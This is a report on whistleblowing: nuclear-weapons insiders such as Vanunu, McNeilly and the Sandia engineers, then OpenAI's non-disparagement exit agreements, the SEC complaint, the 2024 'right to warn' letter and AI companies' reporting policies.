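In the early 1990s Yarynich cautiously gave Blair details of the system, which Blair revealed in an opinion article for the New York Times. In 2003 Yarynich published a book under his own name about American and Russian command systems, through Blair's organisation in the United States. By then he wanted the two countries to share information about how they controlled their weapons and to stop keeping missiles ready for immediate launch. He argued that deterrence would then work with far fewer warheads.

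Neither government was interested. American and Russian officials were still reluctant to talk about Perimeter in 2009, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. When the journalist Nicholas Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, Woolsey said he hoped the Soviets had been more sensible than that. His surprise suggests that Yarynich was right that secrecy was harmful, although a former CIA director may have had other reasons to act surprised.

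Hoffman wrote that Yarynich took personal risks, but did not mention any arrest or other punishment. Yarynich was still afraid in March 2009. When he met Thompson in a dimly lit restaurant in Washington, he kept looking over his shoulder and whispered, according to an extract from Thompson's article in History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*. Yarynich died in Moscow in 2012, aged 75.

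### Mordechai Vanunu's photographs

Mordechai Vanunu worked from 1976 to 1985 as a technician at Israel's nuclear research centre near Dimona, in the Negev desert. Part of the site was a secret underground plant that made material for nuclear weapons. Israel would neither confirm nor deny that it had such weapons, and that is still its policy.

Vanunu had become critical of his government, particularly over the 1982 war in Lebanon, and Dimona's security office questioned him several times about his politics and travels. Before he left, he smuggled in a camera and photographed the plant. In September 1986 he gave the pictures and a detailed description to the Sunday Times in London. The newspaper spent weeks checking them with two nuclear weapons experts, Frank Barnaby and Theodore Taylor.

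Vanunu knew how much plutonium the plant produced, which made it possible to estimate the size of Israel's arsenal. He said the plant made about 30 kilograms a year and each weapon used about four. At that rate, 20 years of production would have been enough for 150 weapons. The estimate assumes that the plant ran at full speed the whole time, so 150 is closer to an upper limit than an actual count. *Revealed*, the newspaper's report (Hounam, 1986), also said that Israel had "almost certainly" started to make thermonuclear weapons. Vanunu was a weaker source for that claim, because he had worked on materials rather than on finished bombs.

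Foreign specialists already believed that Israel had the bomb. *Israel's nuclear ambiguity*, an analysis of the affair, pointed out that this time there was a named source from inside Dimona. Israeli officials refused to comment on the newspaper's report, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies. But by then Israel had already seized Vanunu, which few people would have expected a government to do over an invented story.

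An agent of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, had posed as an American tourist called Cindy and persuaded Vanunu to fly from London to Rome. On September 30, 1986, other agents drugged him there and put him on a cargo ship to Israel. The Sunday Times published his story on October 5, while he was still at sea. Israel admitted about a month later that it was holding him. Vanunu revealed his abduction by writing on his palm that he had been "hijacked in Rome" and pressing it against the window of a police van.

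A court tried him in secret and in March 1988 sentenced him to 18 years for treason and espionage. He served the full term, 11 years of it in solitary confinement, and was released in 2004. Since then he has not been allowed to leave Israel, speak to foreigners without permission or go within 500 metres of an airport, according to *40 years later* (Hall, 2026), an article for a doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. In 2010 he went back to prison for three months for contact with foreigners. Israel has refused to let him join his Norwegian wife in Norway.

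The Israeli government says Vanunu still has secrets to tell. Israel's high court accepted this after seeing material from the authorities, and also found that he wanted to reveal more, according to The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel*. Hall objects that his knowledge is more than 30 years out of date. Outsiders cannot test the court's finding, but a technician who left in 1985 could know nothing first-hand about the plant today. The restrictions may serve to warn other employees as much as to protect old facts. Ellsberg called Vanunu "the preeminent hero of the nuclear era", while the Israeli government regards him as a traitor.

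### William McNeilly's report on Trident

Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines that carry Trident missiles. William McNeilly, a 25-year-old able seaman and engineering technician, served one patrol on one of these submarines, HMS Victorious. In May 2015 he wrote an 18-page report, *The Secret Nuclear Threat*, which called the system a "disaster waiting to happen".

McNeilly alleged 30 faults, including safety problems on board, such as crew members muting missile alarms, and security problems, such as guards failing to check people's identity properly. According to *Trident whistleblower must now contend with outdated, unfair laws*, by the law lecturer Ashley Savage (2015), he also accused the Navy of covering up a collision with a French nuclear submarine. The collision had been in the news since 2009, so McNeilly could add only what shipmates had told him about how serious it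 was.

McNeilly said he had repeatedly raised his concerns with his superiors, who dismissed them, according to Forces News' *No Court Martial For Royal Navy Whistleblower*. On May 5 he sent the report to every major newspaper and to freelance journalists. Six days later nobody had replied. McNeilly (2015) wrote in *Trident nuclear accidents and terrorism are the greatest threats we face* that his worst fear was giving up everything to warn the public and not being heard, rather than "prison or being assassinated." The report made headlines within days of going online. McNeilly had left his post without permission and gone abroad, and he handed himself in when he returned to Britain.

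The Navy called his views "subjective and unsubstantiated", according to The Herald. Later in May the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, told Parliament that the Navy had investigated the concerns. He said most were factually wrong or came from a partial understanding of the system. The rest, he said, drew on past events that the Navy already knew about and that had not weakened the deterrent.

It is hard for outsiders to judge between McNeilly and the Navy. McNeilly was a trainee who could have misread a routine alarm, and he mixed things he had seen with things other sailors had told him. But the Navy was investigating itself, and it did not publish enough for anyone else to check its conclusions. Some of the alleged faults, such as nobody looking at his pass, also took no knowledge of missile engineering to notice.

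McNeilly expected to spend his life in prison, but the Navy never court-martialled him. It discharged him in June 2015 with the phrase "services no longer required". Several publications called this a dishonourable discharge, but The Independent's *Whistleblower William McNeilly who claimed Trident a 'disaster waiting to happen'* made clear that this was McNeilly's description. He lost a well-paid career. The government may have been lenient because a trial would have kept his allegations in the news, although it never gave that as a reason.

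### Parker Jones and the Goldsboro bomb

Some insiders found serious dangers and never told the public. On the night of January 23, 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew members. The plane was carrying two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. One hit a muddy field at high speed and broke apart. The other floated down on its parachute and landed almost undamaged. Officials assured the public there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion.

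Parker Jones supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the switches, wiring and other non-nuclear parts of American bombs. In October 1969 he wrote a short memo, "Goldsboro Revisited, or: How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb", correcting a book in which the physicist Ralph Lapp said that five of the six safety devices on the Goldsboro bomb had failed. Jones counted four devices, but his conclusion was just as alarming.

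A bomb of this type had to go through a series of steps after leaving the plane. Its exit removed pins and started a timer and batteries, its parachute opened, and hitting the ground sent a firing signal. The safety devices were supposed to interrupt this series unless the crew had meant to drop the bomb. But when the plane broke up, the bomb left it in much the same way as in a real attack. By Jones's count, one device gave no protection in the air and the breakup had defeated two more, leaving only the switch that the crew used to change the bomb from "safe" to "arm".

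Jones objected that an ordinary low-voltage current from the cockpit would turn that switch to "arm". A B-52 is full of wires that carry such current, and in a plane that is breaking up, a live wire could easily touch the one leading to the switch. That would have armed the bomb just as if the crew had done it, and the bomb could have exploded when it hit the ground. Jones wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, and that this type of bomb was not safe enough to carry on B-52s that stayed in the air on alert.

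The switch worked at Goldsboro, so the memo describes a bad design and a narrow escape rather than a bomb that nearly went off by itself. Nobody can say how likely the short circuit was, but Jones, whose job was to assess such risks, thought it was believable.

He wrote for colleagues and seems to have suffered no consequences, but the public could not read the memo for 44 years. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it through a freedom of information request while writing *Command and Control*, a history of nuclear weapons accidents, and the Guardian published it in September 2013. Lapp had told readers about the failed safety devices in the 1960s, but the memo gave them an account from the government's own expert.

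### Bob Peurifoy's campaign for safer bombs

Bob Peurifoy joined Sandia as an engineer in 1952 and took charge of its weapon development in 1973. He read accident records and concluded, much as Jones had, that nobody could promise the older weapons would stay safe in an accident. A crash could cross a weapon's wires. The effects of a fire were even harder to predict, because heat melts solder and chars circuit boards, and charred material can conduct electricity along unintended paths.

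Sandia's engineers had already worked out a remedy, which had two main parts:

- A **strong link** is a switch that stays open unless it receives one particular long pattern of electrical pulses. A stray current might supply the right voltage, as Jones feared, but it would almost never supply the pattern.
- A **weak link** is a part that the bomb needs in order to explode and that fails at a fairly low temperature. In a fire it breaks before the strong link does, so the bomb is dead by the time its lock gives way.

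The engineers put both inside a sealed barrier that kept stray electricity away from the detonators. Together these devices would have protected against the Goldsboro fault, because a live wire touching the arming line could no longer have set off the bomb by itself.

Peurifoy wanted the military to add the devices to existing weapons or retire them. In November 1974 he got a Sandia vice-president, Glenn Fowler, to send the government agency that ran the weapons programme a formal letter warning that many weapons then in service did not meet modern safety standards. Peurifoy followed it with years of briefings and memos.

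Weapons with the new devices began to enter service in 1977, but the older ones stayed on bombers ready to take off. Officers acknowledged that accidents happened, but they objected to the cost and preferred to spend the money on new weapons. They also worried that more safety devices would make a bomb more likely to fail in a war. The trade-off was real, though Peurifoy thought they gave safety too little weight. In September 1980 a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks in North Dakota and burned for hours, but a strong wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons.

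In 1990, more than 15 years after Fowler's letter, the Pentagon took the missile that worried Peurifoy most off its alert bombers. Members of Congress and outside scientists had taken up the issue by then. Peurifoy retired the following year. His campaign had not ended his career, since he had become a vice-president of Sandia and kept his security clearance, but he had spent years arguing about weapons that he believed could explode by accident. Few people outside the weapons laboratories had heard of him until he talked to Schlosser for *Command and Control*.

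### Four routes, and the insiders nobody hears about

These people took roughly four routes. Hering asked a question inside the Air Force. Blair and Yarynich published as experts. Vanunu leaked to the press, and so did McNeilly, who says he went to his superiors first. Jones and Peurifoy argued their case as engineers inside the weapons programme.

How severely insiders were punished seems to have depended more on whether they still needed the institution for a job and a clearance than on how many secrets they gave away. Yarynich described one of the most secret systems in the Soviet Union and kept his freedom, while Hering lost his career without disclosing anything. Blair had left, and the state that Yarynich served had collapsed. Peurifoy did depend on his employer, but finding faults in bombs was part of his job and he could offer a repair. Hering was a trainee whose question implied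 that the problem might be the president. But only one or two people took each route, so differences between countries and decades could explain just as much.

The cases are not a random sample either, because they all reached a newspaper or a historian, sometimes by luck. Rosenbaum learned about Hering from a story on an inside page of the New York Times. Jones's memo might still be in a file if Schlosser had not asked for it. Newspapers are more likely to report an abduction than a quiet word with a supervisor, so famous cases probably make punishment look more common than it is. They probably also make insiders look more reliable than they are, because people soon forget mistaken warnings. Insiders who gave up after the first refusal have mostly left no public record.

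Blair cited an Air Force list of nearly 1,500 incidents involving nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, from broken equipment to deliberate violations of safety rules. People who are not famous reported these incidents, presumably as an ordinary part of their jobs.

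## How did OpenAI's exit agreements keep former staff quiet?

For years, people who left OpenAI signed a promise never to criticise the company. They also promised not to tell anyone that they had signed, so hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew about the agreement until *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described it on the news site Vox on May 17, 2024. Five days later, Vox published a second article by Piper, which used hundreds of pages of leaked company documents to explain how OpenAI had persuaded so many people to sign.

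### How the agreement worked

OpenAI's staff often earn more in equity than in salary. The equity vests on a schedule set out in their contracts, and employees assume the company can't take back vested equity any more than it could take back last year's wages. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion at the time, so a few years' equity could be worth millions of dollars.

When someone resigned, OpenAI sent them exit papers that included a general release, a contract in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer. Many companies ask for a release and offer some severance pay in return. OpenAI's went much further, barring the person from criticising the company for the rest of their life and from revealing that the agreement existed.

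In return for these promises, OpenAI only let people keep equity they had already earned. In its separation letter, OpenAI told anyone with vested equity that "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to retain it. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

People could have much less than 60 days in practice. In two cases Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer and review a long contract. One person asked for another week, and a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and got an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity".

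For *OpenAI Fallout*, a commentary on the documents, Mowshowitz (2024) consulted someone who drafts such agreements for a living. This person thought most of what OpenAI had done was normal, but called a seven-day deadline highly unusual and said 21 days was more typical. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI gave people more time when they held out for it, so the deadline put the most pressure on those who believed it was fixed.

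One former employee refused to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him that if he didn't sign, he could not take part in any future tender offer. Shares in a private company have no open market, so staff usually have to wait for these offers, in which the company lets them sell to approved buyers. He would still own his shares, but he might wait years for another way to sell them.

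OpenAI claimed these powers under the incorporation documents of the company that holds its staff's equity. The documents gave OpenAI "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, and let it decide who could sell in a tender offer. There is no evidence that OpenAI ever cancelled anyone's vested equity, and OpenAI says it never did, but it had no need to as long as departing staff kept signing the exit agreements.

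The ban on mentioning the agreement kept its other terms secret. Current staff couldn't learn from former colleagues what they would be asked to sign, and leavers couldn't easily compare notes or organise. The public couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or under contract. Piper thought the agreement explained why so few people were talking when the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, resigned that week. One of them, Jan Leike, did criticise the company a few days after leaving.

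### What Kokotajlo stood to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. He did not mention the exit agreement at first. On May 11 he confirmed in a comment that he had refused to sign it, and that the equity he gave up was probably at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

News outlets later valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. Kokotajlo explained that the 85 percent was a share of the family's wealth with the equity included. If the equity was worth $1.7 million, the family had about $2 million in total and would have kept about $300,000, or about $350,000 if the equity was worth $2 million. Both figures are rough, since he said it was unclear how to value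 the shares.

Kokotajlo had written that he quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it got close to building AI that is generally smarter than people. If he had signed the exit agreement, repeating that opinion would have broken it, and he could not have explained his silence.

Even after his refusal, he was still bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined, so he could give his opinion of OpenAI but not publish its secrets. He wrote that he wanted to keep his "ability to criticize the company", although he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention.

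Most people would find it hard to give up a large and fairly definite sum for a right to speak that might never matter. A reader who replied to Mowshowitz doubted that others had signed out of greed, and asked who would pay millions of dollars to be able to post criticism that few people would care about. The choice probably looked that way to each person who left, but the public was harmed because everyone chose the same way.

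The secrecy clause applied only to people who signed the agreement. Mowshowitz believes everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. Once Kokotajlo refused to sign, he could talk about the agreement openly, and other former employees gave Piper the documents.

### How OpenAI reversed itself

Piper later recalled in an interview that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of Piper's first article. A spokesperson also sent Piper a statement saying the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to OpenAI told Piper that this was a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

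The next day, May 18, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on X. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said the company had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

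Piper's second article compared these statements with the signatures on the documents:

- Kwon and Diane Yoon, who had been in charge of personnel, signed a separation letter that made keeping vested equity conditional on signing the release.
- Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the agreement that contained the lifelong ban on criticism.
- Altman signed the incorporation documents on April 10, 2023. They included the 60-day rule and the company's powers over equity and tender offers.

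Vox asked how these clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman knowing. OpenAI did not answer directly, but Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused.

Executives sign many documents without reading them closely, so a signature does not prove that Altman knew about the clauses. Mowshowitz finds this explanation hard to believe, because a threat to take back earned pay is so unusual that lawyers would hardly add it without consulting the people in charge. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former employees asked in April 2025 to submit their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, alleged in a court declaration that Altman had lied to staff about how much he had known.

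The dates are more damaging to the company as a whole. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February 2024 and started to update its papers in April. But Lightcap's signature was on exit papers with the old terms as late as April 29. Kwon gave a later date for the discovery, but even by his date, OpenAI was still using the threat after people inside the company had recognised it as a mistake.

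On May 22, after Altman's apology, OpenAI announced that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also said it was releasing former employees from the clauses they had signed, unless OpenAI had promised not to criticise them in return. In a memo to former staff, it confirmed that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo appears to have kept the equity he had risked.

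Mowshowitz was not satisfied with the memo because it might not have been legally binding and did not mention tender offers, so OpenAI could still have punished critics by refusing to let them sell their equity. He also suspected that the exception for mutual agreements meant some senior people were still restricted, possibly including Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many people the release reached. AIWI cites an estimate from a LessWrong post that more than 500 former employees may have signed, and counts only five who have publicly confirmed their release. Most people have little reason to announce that a contract no longer applies to them, so the low count doesn't show that OpenAI left the others out. OpenAI said in August 2024 that it had voided the clauses for all current and former employees.

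No court or regulator had ordered OpenAI to back down. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) attributes the reversal to media coverage. The timing supports that explanation, because OpenAI had used the terms for about five years and dropped them within a week of the first article.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

In the summer of 2024, after some current and former staff had published their open letter on the right to warn, OpenAI insiders also filed a complaint about the exit agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed it with a letter to the SEC's chair dated July 1. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, he wrote on behalf of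 "one or more" whistleblowers, whom the letter did not name.

A securities regulator may seem an odd place to take a dispute about AI. But an SEC rule prohibits companies from obstructing people who want to report possible breaches of securities law, and a contract that discourages reports can break the rule even if nobody has enforced it. The rule also covers private companies such as OpenAI. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four allegations from the letter:

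- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements secret, even though the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that the government pays to successful whistleblowers.

Kohn wanted the SEC to fine companies for such agreements even if the companies had since corrected them. That mattered because OpenAI had already promised to drop the non-disparagement terms. The complaint was narrower than the public argument in May. If the SEC had accepted every allegation, OpenAI's staff would have had a firmer right to talk to the authorities, but not to criticise the company in a newspaper.

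OpenAI responded in July that it had made important changes to its exit process to remove the non-disparagement terms. The next month it added that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Both statements described the company's current rules and did not settle whether the old agreements had been illegal.

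On August 1, Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator who has long worked on whistleblower law, wrote to Altman to request copies of the revised agreements (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The answer would have helped test the allegation about consent. Grassley's staff had already asked the company for records twice in July, but had not received them when the letter became public.

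Five other senators asked OpenAI whether it would give up other ways of penalising critics, such as excluding them from tender offers. Kwon replied that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, with some exceptions, NDTV reported. On equity, he only repeated that OpenAI would not cancel equity that people had already earned. OpenAI had earlier told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked. It said it didn't expect this to change, but that was not a promise to let critics sell.

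Neither the SEC nor OpenAI has disclosed any action on the complaint, according to AIWI. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have opened and closed one without telling the public.

### Did other companies use similar terms?

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms, though milder ones than OpenAI's. In July 2024, after public questions about the company's contracts, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had routinely put them in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. McCandlish said the company had never tied them to vested equity. It had begun removing them on June 1, about two weeks after Piper's first article, because they conflicted with its mission. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would not enforce old agreements against people who raised safety concerns, though it would continue to honour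 mutual ones.

Some of these agreements were also secret. Neel Nanda, who now leads a research team at Google DeepMind, left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there. *Neel Nanda's Shortform* describes how Nanda agreed to a secret non-disparagement clause in return for a cash payment. Nanda had no equity for Anthropic to threaten and did not think the company had done anything shady, but regretted having "undervalued my ability to speak freely". Anthropic released Nanda from the clause on request.

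Nanda could have turned down the payment and been no worse off, whereas someone leaving OpenAI who refused to sign would have lost years of earnings. But the result for the public was much the same, because in both cases a former employee could not criticise a leading AI company or explain why they couldn't.

Much less is known about the rest of the industry. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on whether they have stated that their contracts cannot stop staff from reporting safety problems. In the scores AIWI cited in January 2026, Anthropic got 10 out of 10, and OpenAI and Google each got 7. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got zero because they had disclosed no such protection. The institute was grading public statements, so a zero does not prove that a company silences its staff.

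### What AI company staff still cannot say

The 2024 reversal let former staff criticize the company but still barred them from revealing its secrets. When OpenAI (2026) published its revised policy on raising concerns in January 2026, it confirmed that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. It justified this partly by the technology's importance to national security, much as the government justified secrecy in Ellsberg's time.

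OpenAI's policy allows staff to report concerns to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first, but it lists "media leaks" as misconduct. European Union law may protect someone who goes to the press, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. An American employee who showed a reporter an alarming test result could still lose their job.

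OpenAI also has ways to find people who break the rule. In February 2026, according to AIWI, anonymous insiders revealed that its security team had built a special version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and internal messages. The team used it to compare leaked news stories with internal material and work out which employees had seen the information.

Companies have good reason to stop staff from giving valuable research to competitors, but the rules on secrets also leave former staff to judge whether stating an opinion would reveal a secret. Someone who says that a model is dangerous will soon be asked for evidence, which may be confidential, so a cautious person might decide to say nothing.

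AI company staff also have only limited protection against another lifelong ban on criticism. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had allowed it to propose such terms, and that any other frontier AI company could still propose them. Bills in Congress would make contract terms unenforceable if they take away a whistleblower's rights, but those rights would cover reports to the government or within the company, not public criticism.

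## What did the "right to warn" letter ask for, and have companies done it?

The open letter of June 4, 2024 asked AI companies to make four promises about what their staff could say and to whom. Eleven of its thirteen signers worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who signed by name. This pattern fits the signers' claim that some of them feared retaliation, though people can have other reasons to stay anonymous.

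Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Kokotajlo organised it with Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI in 2021. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group for free and compared a right to warn to fire alarms in schools, according to AIWI.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that companies had only weak duties to tell governments what they knew about AI's risks, no duty to tell anyone else, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The signers did not think special forms of corporate governance could fix this. They wrote that, until governments oversaw the companies effectively, staff were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

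Confidentiality agreements allowed staff to raise concerns only with the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help much either, because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers were legal. The signers' case is therefore strongest where regulation is weak. If inspectors had access to the companies, the public would depend less on employees speaking out.

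### The four principles

Under the first principle, a company would not ban criticism about risks, enforce an existing ban, or punish critics through their vested equity. To comply, a company would have to change its contracts, release people who had already signed, and let critics sell their shares on the same terms as everyone else. The promise covers only criticism about risk, so a company could still stop former staff from criticizing it on other subjects.

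The second principle is a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Staff who use an ordinary hotline have to trust the company not to trace them. "Verifiably" suggests that they should be able to check that they are anonymous, perhaps because an outside body runs the system. The company would also have to let the independent organisation receive confidential information.

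The third principle asks companies to support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. Culture is hard to measure, but one test would be whether a researcher could tell an interviewer that their employer was rushing its safety tests and still keep their job.

The fourth principle goes furthest, because it would have companies tolerate some leaks. A company would promise not to retaliate against people who "publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed". The signers agreed that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should try that first. Until then, staff would remain free to go to the public.

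This gives companies a reason to build good reporting channels, since those that do would face fewer leaks. But the signers did not define "adequate" or "failed", or say who should decide. If a board hears a researcher's warning and launches the model anyway, the researcher may think the process has failed while the board thinks it has worked. European whistleblower law partly avoids this problem by setting deadlines for action, after which someone who has reported a concern may be able to go public.

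The fourth principle also has no exception for trade secrets, unlike the third. A document that proves a danger could also help a competitor, or show a criminal how to misuse the model. The signers' only answer was that people should not reveal more than they need to.

### How companies and critics replied in 2024

OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Its spokesperson pointed to an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, and to a new Safety and Security Committee. Google did not respond to requests for comment, according to AIWI. Anthropic had not replied when the Washington Post published Verma and Tiku's *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*.

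OpenAI had introduced the hotline in April 2024, about two months before the letter. It let employees raise concerns with the company, but the signers also wanted a channel to regulators and independent experts. VentureBeat noted that the committee included many of OpenAI's board members, so it was not independent either. Ziegler told CNN that it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments.

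OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. OpenAI has cited national security as well. These are serious objections to the fourth principle, because competitors and foreign governments can read whatever the public reads. They are much weaker objections to the other three, which do not require anyone to publish a secret.

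Juliette Powell, who teaches AI ethics at New York University and has studied employee protests, told TechRepublic that employees' letters "don't amount to much without the support of the public". She also said big technology companies were very unlikely to accept and enforce terms like the letter's.

### Have companies stopped banning criticism?

Companies have done most on the first principle, although OpenAI dropped its exit terms before the letter came out, so the letter didn't cause that change. OpenAI said in a November 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that it had kept non-disparagement clauses only in mutual agreements.

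Anthropic has made the clearest promise. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a framework for managing catastrophic risks, commits the company not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. If it offers someone a non-disparagement clause, that person can still raise safety concerns and tell others that the clause exists. Nanda's secret 2022 agreement would not have met that standard.

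Google DeepMind told the institute that its agreements restrict only public disclosure and leave staff free to report internally or to regulators. The institute had asked about confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses together, so the answer doesn't show whether Google DeepMind bans criticism. xAI has not publicly committed to keeping its contracts from blocking safety reports.

Meta has done the opposite, at least outside AI. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, wrote *Careless People*, a critical book about the company. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Meta then enforced an arbitration clause in her contract that barred her from promoting it. At a London event in November 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation turned toward Facebook. An AI researcher at Meta could reasonably take the case as a warning, even though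 the book was not mainly about AI risk.

### Can staff report concerns anonymously?

It is hard to check whether companies follow the second principle without seeing their reporting policies. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) started a campaign to get companies to publish them. More than 35 people and organisations signed up in support, including Kokotajlo and Russell. One AI company, which AIWI has not named, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

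*AI Companies*, the open call from AIWI's campaign, sets out three levels of openness about reporting policies. At level 0, a company says only that it has a policy. At level 1, it publishes the policy. At level 2, it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as how many reports it resolved and how many people complained of retaliation. AIWI argues that a reporting policy contains no trade secrets, and that companies such as Heineken and the chip-equipment maker ASML already publish theirs.

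The table shows where the five companies stood between November 2025 and January 2026. Most details of what each policy covers come from the companies' own survey answers. Meta is not in the survey, so its row relies on the scores in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The last column gives each company's overall score from that analysis.

| Company | Is the policy public? | Does it cover safety concerns that involve no breach of law? | Can staff report anonymously? | Score out of 10 |
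|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | In part | Yes | Yes | 4.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Code of conduct only | Yes | Yes | 4.9 (for Google) |
| Meta | Not in full | No AI safety provisions found | Yes | 2.2 |
| xAI | No | No | Yes, but with no stated technical safeguards | 1.0 |

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its policy. That version was three pages long, and the January 2026 revision has 13. The revision treats AI safety as a separate kind of concern, with examples such as weak safeguards and gaps in the model launch process. People can use the Integrity Line to exchange messages with the company without giving their names, and OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that would identify them.

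Staff have no obvious way to confirm that, so the system is anonymous but perhaps not "verifiably" so. The company's reported use of ChatGPT to trace leaks may also have weakened their trust. The policy does not name an independent expert organisation that staff can turn to.

OpenAI's compliance team reviews safety concerns with relevant experts and can pass them to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI says the aim is to find out whether "the right decision makers" are deciding with enough information. This would help if a warning had never reached the people in charge, but it would do less for a researcher who thinks those people have all the facts and are making a reckless choice.

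AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. It judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI still found no appeal process and no assurance that staff could enforce the company's promises in court beyond their existing legal rights.

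Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) noted that Anthropic was the first company to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. The published part covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report a breach anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the report concerns the executive in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, at least one recipient must be a board member. An employee who thinks the Responsible Scaling Policy itself is too weak would have to use another channel, because that concern is not a breach.

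Google DeepMind's answers are harder to assess. It told the Future of Life Institute that it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. But the institute gave Google 0 out of 10 for acknowledging reports within 7 days and 2 out of 10 for giving feedback within three months. The public can't look up the deadlines, though they may be in an internal policy that Google's staff can read and the graders did not see.

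### Can staff go to the public?

Progress on the third principle is mixed. OpenAI's policy promises to protect "robust and good faith internal discussion", but its rules on outside reporting cover only public authorities, and the signers also wanted staff to be able to talk to independent experts and the public. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who said the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

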